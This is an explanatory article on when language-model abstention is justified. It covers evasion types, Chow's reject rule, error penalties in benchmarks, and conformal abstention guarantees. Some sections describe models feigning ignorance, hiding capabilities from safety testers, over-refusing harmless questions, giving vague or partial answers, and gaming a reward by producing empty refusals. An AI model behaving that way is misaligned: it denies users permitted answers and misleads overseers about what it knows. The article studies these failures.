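# When Abstaining Is a Correct Answer and When It Is Evasion

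## What abstention is and what can make it evasive

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes respond to a question without answering it. They may say "I don't know", ask a question in return, or apologize and refuse. This is called abstention. A model that always answers will produce fluent falsehoods on questions beyond its ability. But a model that declines too readily is of little use, and one that gives a false reason for declining misleads people about itself. Whether a given abstention was right usually depends on facts that people can't learn from the reply alone.

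Suppose someone asks three systems for the most paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day. The usual figure is 4 grams. All three reply: "I'm sorry, I can't tell you that." The first is a small model that comes up with a different number each time someone presses it. The second would say 4 grams nearly every time if it answered, but its safety training has made it avoid drug doses, since questions about doses resemble questions about overdoses. The third does not have the figure in memory, yet it has a search tool that it did not use, and almost any page on the drug would have supplied the answer. Only the small model clearly did the right thing. (Saying that a model "knows" an answer need mean no more than that it would usually give the right one if it had to answer.)

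### Basic terms

Abstention is any response that withholds a definite answer, including a clarifying question or an "I don't know". A refusal is an abstention on grounds of harm, policy or sensitivity, whether or not the system knows the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention, instead uses "refusal" for all abstention. It also treats abstention as a matter of degree, so a model that says it cannot answer and then guesses has partly abstained.

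A hallucination is a plausible falsehood stated confidently. Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its answer being right, and calibration is how closely that probability matches how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers a well-calibrated system gives at 70% confidence are right.

Over many questions, a system's coverage is the share it answers, and its risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. For example, a test has 100 questions, of which 80 have an answer and 20 have none. A system that answers 60 of the 80, gets 54 right, and declines the other 40 questions on the test has a coverage of 60% and a risk of 10%, since 6 of its 60 answers are wrong.

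The 20 abstentions on questions without an answer are uncontroversial, but the 20 on answerable questions are harder to judge. If the system would have got 18 of them right, answering would have raised coverage to 80% and left risk at 10%, so abstaining was a loss. If it would have got only 2 right, answering would have tripled the risk to 30%. The usual measures don't distinguish these cases. The over-conservativeness score, one of the measures Wen and colleagues list, is the share of questions fit for an answer that the system declines, which is 25% in both cases. Abstention precision, another, counts all 20 as mistakes, even though abstention recall counts a wrong answer to the same kind of question as a failure to abstain. An abstention is unwarranted if the system would have answered the question correctly often enough for the stakes, so identifying unwarranted abstentions requires finding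 out what the system would have said.

### Three grounds for declining

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining into three categories. The first is a problem with the question, which may be ambiguous or incomplete, ask for something that no human or model could know, or come with documents that contradict each other. The second is that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, so any answer would probably be wrong. The third is that answering may conflict with human values, for example because it would endanger someone's safety or privacy, or because the user wants a personal opinion from the model as though it were a person.

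In the preprint of the survey, Wen and colleagues (2024) combined these with a simple rule. The system scores the question for answerability, the draft answer for confidence, and both for their fit with human values, then abstains if any score falls below its threshold. In the published version, a zero on any score still means full abstention, but between the extremes the designer may choose a rule that lets the system answer in part. The simpler rule is sensible engineering, but it also makes a bare "I can't help with that" uninformative, because the user can't tell which score was too low.

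Each ground for abstaining can be false in a given case. "That question has no answer" is false when the question has one natural reading and some record settles it. "It depends on the patient" is a fair reply to a general question about paracetamol limits, since children need lower ones, but it doesn't answer someone who has specified a healthy adult. People under questioning do the same thing when they attack the question. The Journal of Accountancy describes an interviewee who tells an auditor that nobody cares about the supporting documents because the two transactions could not possibly be material.

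"I don't know" is false when the same system reliably gives the right answer once the wording or the setting changes. It can also be true but not enough, as when a system correctly reports that it doesn't remember the answer but doesn't use its search tool. Wen and colleagues argue that after abstaining, a system should, where it makes sense, retrieve more material or ask the user for what is missing.

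Human values don't justify a refusal when the answer would harm nobody, or would add nothing to what the leaflet in the packet already tells every buyer. One such failure is over-refusal, in which a system turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Whether a refusal based on human values is justified doesn't depend on what the system knows. A model is right to decline to explain how to make a nerve agent whether or not it could. Proof that a system had the answer therefore refutes "I don't know" but doesn't show that "I won't say" was unjustified.

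### The forms evasion takes

Evasion is an abstention or vague reply whose ground, either the real one or the stated one, does not justify withholding the answer. The richest catalogue of its forms comes from the study of politicians. The psychologist Peter Bull, who published a typology with Kate Mayer in 1993, counts at least 35 ways of not replying in The Psychologist's *Slippery politicians?* (2003). Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, a contest for programs that detect evasion, manage with nine labels in three groups, which they applied to some 3,400 questions and answers from interviews with four US presidents:

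| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit |
| Ambivalent | Implicit, general, partial, dodging, deflection |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claims ignorance, clarification |

The groups follow an earlier distinction from the study of argument. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) separates "opting out", where everyone can see that no answer is coming ("No comment"), from evasive "answers", which give no more information but don't look like non-answers. Politicians seldom opt out. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) reports that 59% of replies in the contest's training data are ambivalent and 10% are clear non-replies.

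Of the four forms of evasion that matter most for language models, feigned ignorance is the one that is hard to spot among the clear non-replies. For example, a user with a headache asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and the system replies that it has no information on dosage, but in a pharmacy quiz the same system answers 4 grams. The ignorance counts as feigned if the system's claim about itself is false, whether or not it wishes to deceive. The encyclopedia article *Evasion (ethics)* lists pleading ignorance as one way of declining to answer, along with deferring the answer and placing the responsibility on someone else, which chatbots tend to do with phrases like "please consult a professional". Thomas and colleagues' scheme applies the label "claims ignorance" to true and false claims alike. The label describes the text correctly, but to find out whether the ignorance is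 feigned, someone has to ask the question again in another way.

Deflection changes the subject. Clayman (2001), in *Answers and Evasions*, recounts how a media adviser coached Al Gore during an interview, telling him, "Don't be afraid to turn their questions." If abortion came up, Gore was to say that he wanted to talk about the new direction for the country. A chatbot does the same when it answers the dosage question with advice to rest and drink water. A speaker can also keep the topic but change the question. In *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May*, Bull found that May replied to 11% of Jeremy Corbyn's questions over 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions. She often ignored or modified the question, or implied that she had already dealt with it.

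In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) list topic deflection, government-aligned narratives and persuasive counter-narratives among the ways models avoid politically sensitive questions without explicitly refusing. The two kinds of narrative argue for something else instead of answering. Wen and colleagues class ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. The difference is slight for the person asking, who still gets no answer and is also not told that the question went unanswered.

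A strategically vague reply stays on the subject but commits to nothing, as in "The right dose depends on many factors, and experts advise caution." Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, use the term "strategic vagueness" for weasel words, equivocation and excessive hedging that give an illusion of engagement and leave the user to work out what the model meant. They say its purpose is to keep deniability, but no one can tell that from a single reply. Bull had to add a similar category for May, the non-specific response to a specific question, according to the South China Morning Post's *British PM Theresa May is a grand master at dodging questions*. Hedging is not a fault in itself. When the evidence supports a range of answers, an honest reply reflects that range, and the hedge becomes evasive only when the system has a narrower answer to give. Srivastav and colleagues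 also use the term "safetyism" for over-cautious blocking of legitimate questions. This category describes a motive more than a form, since it includes flat refusals, moralising and changes of subject.

A partial reply may be the most dangerous of the four. The system gives the standard advice that paracetamol comes in 500-milligram tablets and that adults take one or two every four to six hours, but it omits the daily limit, which is the one thing the user asked for. Someone who took two tablets every four hours around the clock would take 6 grams a day. The contest labels this kind of reply "partial", and García-Ferrero and colleagues call it information omission.

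According to Nevrkla (2017), Galasiński defines an evasive answer as one that is irrelevant to the question but presented as relevant. This definition fits deflection well but misses feigned ignorance, which is relevant and untrue.

Open non-replies are easy for a reader or a program to recognise from the text, but ambivalent replies are harder. In the validation data of Thomas and colleagues, annotators' agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for telling a clear reply from a clear non-reply, but 0.65 and 0.71 for the two comparisons that involve ambivalent replies. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) prints an exchange in which an interviewer asks how something changes Finland's place in the world, and the reply begins, "Well, first of all, the context in which I said that was". This opening could lead to an answer or avoid one.

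Programs also have trouble telling ambivalent replies from clear ones. The best entry scored 0.89 out of 1 on the three groups and 0.68 on the nine labels. Kawada sorted the errors of a version of the runner-up system and found that 55% mistook an ambivalent reply for a clear reply, while only 3% confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply. Thomas and colleagues themselves warn against treating the labels as judgments of a speaker's honesty or intent.

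Bull explains why people dodge questions using a theory from Janet Bavelas and her colleagues, which holds that people equivocate when they have to reply but every direct reply would harm them in some way. For example, someone who is asked by a friend about the friend's unsuitable present might say how thoughtful it was. In 2001 David Dimbleby asked Tony Blair whether he was ashamed of British railways. "Yes" would have damaged his government and "no" would have been hard to believe, so he said he was not proud of them. That year's election broadcasts allowed a test of the theory, because the same party leaders faced both voters and professional interviewers. According to The Psychologist, the leaders replied to 73% of the voters' questions and 47% of the interviewers', and 58% of the interviewers' questions had no good reply, compared with 19% of the voters'. Because the politicians were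 the same, their character cannot explain the gap, although deciding which questions have no good reply takes judgement. A language model has no social standing to protect, but training could put it in a similar position. If the people who rate its replies mark down both blunt answers and blunt refusals, a vague reply will score best.

### Why an evasive answer is not a hallucinated one

Unlike a hallucination, which contains a false claim, an evasive reply can be true in every sentence. It is true, for example, that doses depend on many factors and that rest is good advice for a headache. Checking such a reply against a reference work won't reveal the problem, because the fault is in what the reply leaves out. Feigned ignorance does contain a falsehood, but a reference work won't reveal that either, because the falsehood is about what the system knows.

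Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained one model to write hallucinations, meaning claims that contradict the source document or have no support in it, and another to detect them. The writing model received a higher reward the harder its text was to detect, provided that the text passed a check for being a real hallucination. One way to pass was to leave out the correct answer, and the model began producing refusals and empty replies, which leave out the correct answer but make no false claim about the document. Yang and colleagues describe these as neither hallucinated nor correct, and they had to add a separate filter and a penalty to suppress them. Any test that treats a missing correct answer as evidence of a made-up one risks mistaking abstention for hallucination in the same way.

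Hallucinations raise a system's risk, while evasion lowers its coverage. Evasion also lowers risk if the system mostly evades the questions it is weak on, so a developer who tracks only the error rate may think a model is improving when it is just answering fewer questions.

### Four questions to ask of a declined answer

Could the question be answered at all? Would the system's best answer probably have been right? Were the stakes high enough to withhold it? Was the stated reason the real one? For the three systems that would not give a paracetamol limit, the verdicts come out differently:

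| | Small model | Model that avoids doses | Model with an unused search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best answer probably right? | No | Yes | Yes, after a search |
| Stakes high enough to withhold it? | Yes: a wrong limit can injure | No: the packet has the figure | No, once it has searched |
| Stated reason the real one? | Yes | No: "can't" stands for "won't" | In part: it had not looked |

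"Best answer" has to mean the best answer the system could produce with the means at its disposal. Otherwise, a system could use its failure to search as an excuse for abstaining. The stakes include the damage a wrong answer may do, and the worse that damage, the surer a system should be before it answers. The answering threshold is the probability of being right above which answering is better than abstaining. A right answer may also do damage, as with the nerve agent, and then no degree of certainty helps. Both kinds of damage have to be weighed against the harm of not answering, since someone with a headache who isn't given a figure may well guess one.

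An abstention can pass the first three counts and fail the last. Suppose a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and a model that could explain it replies that it is unfamiliar with the subject. The model was right to withhold the answer, but it gave a false reason, and anyone who relies on that reason, such as a safety tester, will underestimate what the model can do. To detect this, the tester needs evidence from outside the reply, either from asking the same question in other settings or from measurements inside the model.

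## Decision theory: when declining beats answering

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on how much a right answer helps, how much a wrong one harms, and what happens if it gives none. C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the exact relation in a 1957 paper that derived the best rule for machines that read printed characters. Suppose a bank's machine scans a smudged digit on a cheque that could be a 4 or a 9. If it picks the wrong one, a false figure enters the accounts, and if it rejects the cheque, a clerk has to look at it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) returns to the trade-off between errors and rejections. Ashok Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

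### Chow's rule

Let C be the value of a correct answer, W the value of a wrong one and D the value of declining. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. Answering brings C with probability p and W with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pC + (1 − p)W. Declining brings D for certain. Answering is therefore better when

pC + (1 − p)W > D.

Moving W to the right-hand side gives p(C − W) > D − W. As long as a correct answer is worth more than a wrong one, dividing by C − W gives the rule:

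p > (D − W) / (C − W).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. Suppose a correct reading of the cheque costs the bank nothing, having a clerk check it costs 10 cents, and an error costs $2 to correct. The threshold is (−0.10 + 2) / (0 + 2), or 95%. If the clerk cost 50 cents, the threshold would fall to 75%. Only the relative sizes of the differences between the three values matter, so converting them to another currency or adding a dollar to each doesn't change the threshold.

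At the extremes, the system should always answer if declining is no better than a wrong answer, and never answer if declining is as good as a correct one.

A system with several candidate answers picks the most probable one and compares its probability with the threshold. This shortcut treats all errors as equally serious. Chow's 1957 paper also covers errors that differ in seriousness. For example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9. In that case, the system calculates the expected loss from each possible answer and from declining, and chooses the option with the lowest. Similarly, for the daily limit of paracetamol, wrongly answering "3 grams" leaves someone with a headache, while "40 grams" could kill them. A system choosing between 4 and 3 can therefore answer with less confidence than one choosing between 4 and 40.

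As the threshold rises, preventing each additional error means losing more correct answers. At a threshold of 80%, the least certain answers that the system still gives have one chance in five of being wrong. Withholding five of them prevents one error and loses four correct answers. At 95%, preventing one more error means losing 19 correct answers. Chow proved this relation in general in 1970 and remarked that eliminating the last few errors usually means rejecting too many cases.

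### Error penalties and credit for abstaining

Tests of language models often give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty. Putting these values into Chow's rule gives a threshold of L/(1 + L).

A tester could instead leave wrong answers at 0 and give partial credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a penalty of L for errors is strategically equivalent to a credit of t = L/(1 + L) for abstentions. The credit version gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from every score gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, and dividing by 1 − t then gives 1, 0 and −L, because t/(1 − t) = L. Neither step changes which of two strategies scores higher. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026)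 uses the intermediate scores, 1 − t, 0 and −t, to evaluate several methods and to train some of them.

| Error penalty L | Answering threshold, and equivalent credit for abstaining | Expected score for answering when 60% sure | Expected score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The expected scores are for the penalty version, in which abstaining earns 0, so a system should answer whenever its expected score is positive. The penalty and credit versions rank systems identically, but their scores can differ widely. With L = 9, a system that declines every question scores 0 under the penalty version and 0.9 under the credit version.

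Examiners penalized wrong answers long before anyone tested language models. If a multiple-choice exam has five options per question and deducts a quarter of a point for each error, a candidate should answer when their chance of being right is above 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A blind guess has exactly that chance, so the penalty only removes the reward for guessing blindly. A candidate who can rule out one option has a 25% chance and should guess. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise the threshold to 75% and 90%, so candidates should leave some questions blank even when they probably know the answer. Candidates can adjust because they know the marking scheme. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the question, four leading models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose.

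### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an "I don't know". The penalty for an error, L, is then 0, so a model scores higher on average by answering whenever it has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer scores zero, the same as abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Suppose a question has a finite number of possible answers, at least one of which is correct. The test-taker may have no idea which one it is, but the probabilities it assigns to each answer being right must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, which is higher than the score for abstaining.

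Under this scoring, someone who knows nothing about a stranger's birthday should therefore guess a date, which earns an expected 1/365 of a point. A penalty of more than 1/364 of a point for a wrong date would make declining the better choice. Making a system more knowledgeable doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since there will always be some questions it can't answer. A developer who picks the model version with the highest accuracy will tend to pick one that guesses, even if nobody on the team wants it to.

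### A cap on errors or a floor on coverage

It can be hard to judge how much worse an error is than declining. A hospital may be unable to say how many hours of a radiologist's time equal one missed tumour. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two that don't require this judgement. One caps the risk and answers as many questions as the cap allows. The other sets a minimum coverage and makes the risk as low as it can. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which is to answer a question when the expected loss from answering is below some cut-off and to decline when it is above.

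When all errors are equally bad, the best strategy is to answer the questions the system is surest of first, so the only choice left is how many to answer. If the system declined one question and answered another it was less sure of, swapping the two would lower risk without changing coverage.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The system is 95% sure of its answer on 40 of them, 80% sure on 30 and 50% sure on the other 30, and these probabilities are accurate. With risk capped at 10%, it can answer all of the first group and 20 of the second, for an expected 6 errors in 60 answers. It picks the 20 at random because it is equally sure of all 30. A minimum coverage of 60% leads to the same choice. An error penalty of 4 also puts the threshold at 80%, where answering and declining the second group are equally good. Capping risk at 10% doesn't ensure that the system is at least 90% sure of each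 answer, since a third of the answers here have a 20% chance of being wrong.

A cap on risk and a penalty for errors can lead to different decisions when the mix of questions changes. If we add 100 easy questions that the system is 99% sure of, it can now answer all of the 80% questions and 20 of the 50% ones under the same 10% cap, because the easy answers lower the overall error rate. Under a penalty of 4, it would still decline every 50% question, which is the right choice if an error does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A cap on risk alone can therefore lead a system to give answers whose expected harm outweighs their expected benefit.

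### Missing knowledge and questions without a single answer

A system may be only 50% sure because it lacks a fact that others have, or because the question has no single answer. The wording may be ambiguous, or the outcome may still be undecided, as with tomorrow's coin toss. Chow's rule produces the same decision in all these cases because it uses only the probability, but the remedies differ. More reading can supply a missing fact but cannot show which of two meanings the user had in mind. For the coin toss, "50%" is a complete answer, so replying "I don't know" would withhold information the system has.

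*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting method by Feng and colleagues that distinguishes the two kinds of doubt. It declines to forecast because of "ambiguity", judged by how much errors varied in training, or "novelty", when the input looks unlike the training data. A language model that did the same could tell the user whether to look elsewhere or to rephrase the question.

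### Looking it up or asking

Even Chow's machines had more than two options, since an operator could rescan a rejected character. A chatbot with a search tool can look for the answer, and any chatbot can ask the user what they meant. Each option takes time, money or patience, and is worth taking if the expected improvement in the result outweighs what it takes.

The system from the introduction did not have the paracetamol limit in memory and left its search tool unused. Suppose that it would guess correctly 60% of the time and that the error penalty is 9. Guessing then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3.0. Declining scores 0, so "I don't know" is much better than a guess. Suppose also that searching loses 0.05 points to delay and finds a page on the drug 90% of the time, after which the system is right 98% of the time. Before the delay is subtracted, an answer based on the page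 has an expected score of 0.98 − 0.02 × 9, or 0.80, and if the search fails, the system can still decline and score 0. Searching first therefore has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.05, or 0.67, compared with 0 for saying "I don't know" without searching.

By contrast, searching isn't worthwhile for the birthday of a private person. If a search has a 1% chance of finding it, the gain is 0.008 points, less than the 0.05-point penalty for searching, so the right reply is "I don't know" without a search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) notes that searching greatly improves answers to knowledge-heavy questions, but that researchers have paid little attention to how efficiently models use search tools.

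Suppose the user asks for "the maximum dose" without saying who will take it, and there is a 70% chance that they mean an adult. A system that knows the adult limit with 99% certainty has about a 69% chance of answering the intended question correctly, which gives an expected score of about −2.1. Searching won't help, because it can't reveal who will take the drug. Asking "Is this for an adult or a child?" might lose 0.1 points for trying the user's patience, but it would raise the chance of a correct answer to 99%, for a score of about 0.8. It may be even better to give the adult limit, label it clearly, and add that the limit for children is lower.

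The right moment to decline also varies. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which covers models that use tools to carry out tasks, treats abstention as a choice that the system reconsiders whenever it learns something. The system should stop before doing anything if a request is clearly faulty or needs a tool it doesn't have. Other problems, such as conflicting records, appear only after it has used its tools, so it has to explore first. A model can also think longer before deciding. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) has a model give up partway through its reasoning if the probability of eventual success falls too low. The decision depends on the eventual result because the model may still correct a wrong intermediate answer or spoil a right one.

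### Facts that appear once in the training data

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces false answers even if the text contains no errors. In their example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

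The errors fall on facts that never appear in the training text, and the share of facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how many errors to expect. The model can memorize the facts that appear once, so it need not get those wrong. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds that a birdwatcher sees are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, about a fifth of those that come up later will be new to the model. It can't work these out from the text, because birthdays follow no pattern. But it has learned to imitate text in which a date usually follows the words "was born on", so it supplies one, and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

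The exact theorem is a little weaker. For birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ one-off share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration in a special sense. It is the gap between how often the model's own output consists of responses to which it gives a high probability and how often the training text does. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, a one-off share of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18%. With a million examples it guarantees only about 8%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the bound is nearly as tight as it could be, by constructing a model that memorizes every fact it has seen, picks a random date for the others, and has an error rate close to the one-off share.

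A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but this raises its δ. The proof counts "I don't know" as a valid response, so a model that memorized its training text and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors. But it would abstain far more often than the training text does, so its δ would be about 20%, which cancels the theorem's bound. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, and so pushes the model away from this behaviour. Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training text doesn't solve the problem, since the theorem already allows for plenty of them. The model would still learn how often people in the text abstain, but it needs to learn to abstain when it doesn't know the answer itself. Later training can teach it that if the scoring doesn't reward guessing.

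The theorem covers an idealized case in which facts are random and independent and each can be written in only one way. It is not useful for facts that appear many times in training data, such as the capitals of countries. It also doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, since real references tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are a poor way of storing such lists.

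### What the rule leaves open

Chow's rule needs the true probability of being right, but a system has only an estimate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and declining scores 0. A system that estimates its chance of being right at 95%, but is right only 70% of the time, will answer and lose an average of 2 points per question instead of gaining 0.5. A system that estimates 60%, but is right 95% of the time, will decline and miss an average gain of 0.5 points per question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different kinds of answer did better on satellite and aerial images.

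Stating a threshold does not guarantee that a model will apply it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer multiple-choice questions only when their confidence was above a given level. A prompt written for OpenAI's GPT-4o had little effect on Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings at a threshold of 100%, which no answer can exceed. Thirteen got the model to abstain more than 80% of the time.

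The rule also requires agreement on the penalty for a wrong answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is consistent with any penalty above zero, and so with any confidence threshold between 0% and 100%. An invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift, but users rarely say how much harm an error would do. Two people can therefore agree on how sure a system was and still disagree about whether it should have answered.

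The expected score doesn't depend on why a model declines. If a model is 98% sure of an answer and says "I don't know" when a wrong answer carries a penalty of 9, it loses an expected 0.8 points whether it misjudged its own knowledge or feigned ignorance. A model can also follow the rule by accident. Suppose it is 40% sure of a fact about a politically sensitive event and declines because its training steers it away from the subject. Declining was the right choice, but the model would have done the same at 99%. To discover this, a tester would have to ask about a sensitive fact that the model knows well.

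## Statistical guarantees: conformal methods for deciding when to decline

Chow's rule goes wrong when a system misjudges its own chance of being right. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that can guarantee a limit on wrong answers even when the system's own estimates are poor. The developer tests the system on questions with known answers and uses the results to set how confident it must be before it answers. The guarantee holds if future questions resemble the test questions. But most of these guarantees don't limit how many questions the system declines unnecessarily.

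### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any rough measure of doubt into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it with image labels, but it works the same way for a multiple-choice quiz. The developer sets aside a calibration set of 1,000 questions that the model never saw in training, together with their correct answers. The model gives each option a probability, and the score for a question is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model was badly wrong.

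The developer then ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes as the cut-off the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where n is the number of calibration questions, α is the error rate the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 questions and an error rate of 10%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 900.9, so the cut-off is the 901st score. Suppose that score is 0.8. For a new question, the set then includes every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 75% to a paracetamol limit of 4 grams, 21% to 3 grams and 2% to each of two other figures, the set is "3 grams or 4 grams".

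This works because, when the score of the new question's correct option is ranked with the other 1,000 scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places. The chance that it lands in the first 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Random probabilities would give the same guarantee, but the sets would contain most of the options and be useless. The new question must be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which in practice means that all of them are random draws from the same pool.

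A chatbot usually has to give one answer. It could decline whenever its prediction set contains more than one option, but the 90% guarantee would not apply to the answers it gave. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, 600 get a set with a single option and 400 get a set with every option. The 400 full sets always contain the right answer, so all 100 permitted misses may fall among the 600 single answers, in which case about 17% of those would be wrong. Methods for abstention therefore directly calibrate the decision to answer.

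### Conformal abstention

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, base the decision to abstain on how consistent a model's answers are. The model answers each question several times, then judges which of its answers mean the same thing. If the agreement reaches a calibrated cut-off, the system answers; otherwise it says "I don't know".

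The cut-off comes from conformal risk control, a generalization of conformal prediction that limits the average of any loss that can only fall as the cut-off gets stricter. Here the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. A stricter cut-off can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but never the reverse. The method picks the most lenient cut-off for which

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

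where w is the number of calibration questions that the system answers wrongly. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the new question is also one it gets wrong. With 1,000 calibration questions and a cap of 5%, w can be at most 49.

In a test with 900 calibration questions and a 5% cap, the system declined 32% of questions when it used the agreement score and 61% when it used a score based on the probability that the model assigned to the wording of its answer. Both versions stayed within the cap, so meeting the guarantee did not reveal that one declined nearly twice as often as the other.

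On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues used 800 calibration questions and capped wrong answers at 10% of all questions. When the score was a plain count of matching answers, the system declined every question, possibly because whole-number counts produce many ties and a cut-off has to admit all of a tied group or none of it. With a refined version of the count, the system declined 65% of questions and gave wrong answers to 7.1% of all questions. That is within the cap, but because the system answered only 35% of the questions, about 20% of its answers were wrong.

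### Errors per question and errors per answer

The cap in conformal abstention applies to the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, which equals its coverage multiplied by its risk. Very different systems can meet the same cap. With 1,000 questions and a cap of 5%, all three of these do:

| System | Answers given | Wrong answers | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Risk |
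|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Answers one question in ten | 100 | 50 | 5% | 50% |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always abstains has no loss. Their cap suits an operator who wants to limit the total number of wrong answers sent out in a day, but it is less useful to someone who has just received an answer and wants to know whether to trust it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the 2024 method in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They argue that the probability that the system is right when it answers is more useful, because anyone can see whether it answered.

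*FactTest*, by Nie, Hou and colleagues, instead limits the chance that a hallucination passes as truthful, so its error rate is a fraction of the model's wrong answers. If a model would get 600 of 1,000 questions wrong, a 5% limit lets about 30 wrong answers through. If the test is so strict that only 30 right answers also get through, half of the answers users see are wrong.

### Limiting the risk among given answers

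A method for capping the risk itself is older than conformal abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed it for networks that label images. The developer chooses a target risk and an acceptable chance, δ, that the guarantee fails. An algorithm sorts a labelled sample by the network's confidence and searches for the most lenient cut-off that meets the target. A low error rate in the sample may be luck, so the algorithm works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If the network gives m answers in the sample and w are wrong, this upper bound is the value of b that solves

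Σ (from j = 0 to w) C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing w or fewer errors if the true error rate is b.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the network labelled almost 60% of the images. They counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the network labelled 79% of the pictures with a target error rate of 1%, and 0.92% of its labels on new pictures were wrong.

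The bound is strict when there is little data. If none of the m answers is wrong, the equation reduces to b = 1 − δ^(1/m). To show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5%, a system needs at least 59 calibration answers, even if all of them are correct. For a 1% cap, it needs at least 299.

Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one of them looks good by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, therefore divide δ by the number of candidate cut-offs. With 100 candidates, the number of flawless answers required rises from 59 to 149. Under their theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, either the risk is within the cap or the method finds no acceptable cut-off, in which case the system answers nothing. The algorithm they print leaves out the division, so the theorem doesn't cover it as printed.

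Other researchers have tried to let systems answer more often. According to *LEC* (2025), strict bounds often reduce the number of correct answers a system may give, and at low risk targets they sometimes leave no workable cut-off. The paper's own method came much closer to the target. In one test with a 5% cap, its risk averaged 4.97% over 500 random splits of the data, so the risk probably exceeded 5% in many of them.

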